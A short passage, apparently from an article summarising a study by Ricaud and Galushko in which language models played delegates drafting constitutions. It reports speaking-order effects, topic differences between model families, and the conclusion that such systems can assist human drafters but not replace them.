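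The debates were not much like real bargaining. In two of the six model families the Hegemon voted for everything, and in the others its opposition had no measurable effect on which topics the constitutions covered, because one vote could not defeat a clause. A real convention cannot safely ignore a dissenter who has an army. The character who spoke first, only because its file came first in alphabetical order, supplied 36 per cent of the clauses whose origin could be traced, compared with about 15 per cent for each of the other regular debaters.

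Ricaud and Galushko conclude that such systems can assist human drafters but cannot replace them. Most of the models were small or no longer new, so better ones might write more complete clauses, but the delegates would still have to decide which model to use. Half of the clauses from one model family concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12 per cent from another. A government that supplied the AI could therefore influence the convention's agenda, much as MacArthur controlled the agenda in Japan.
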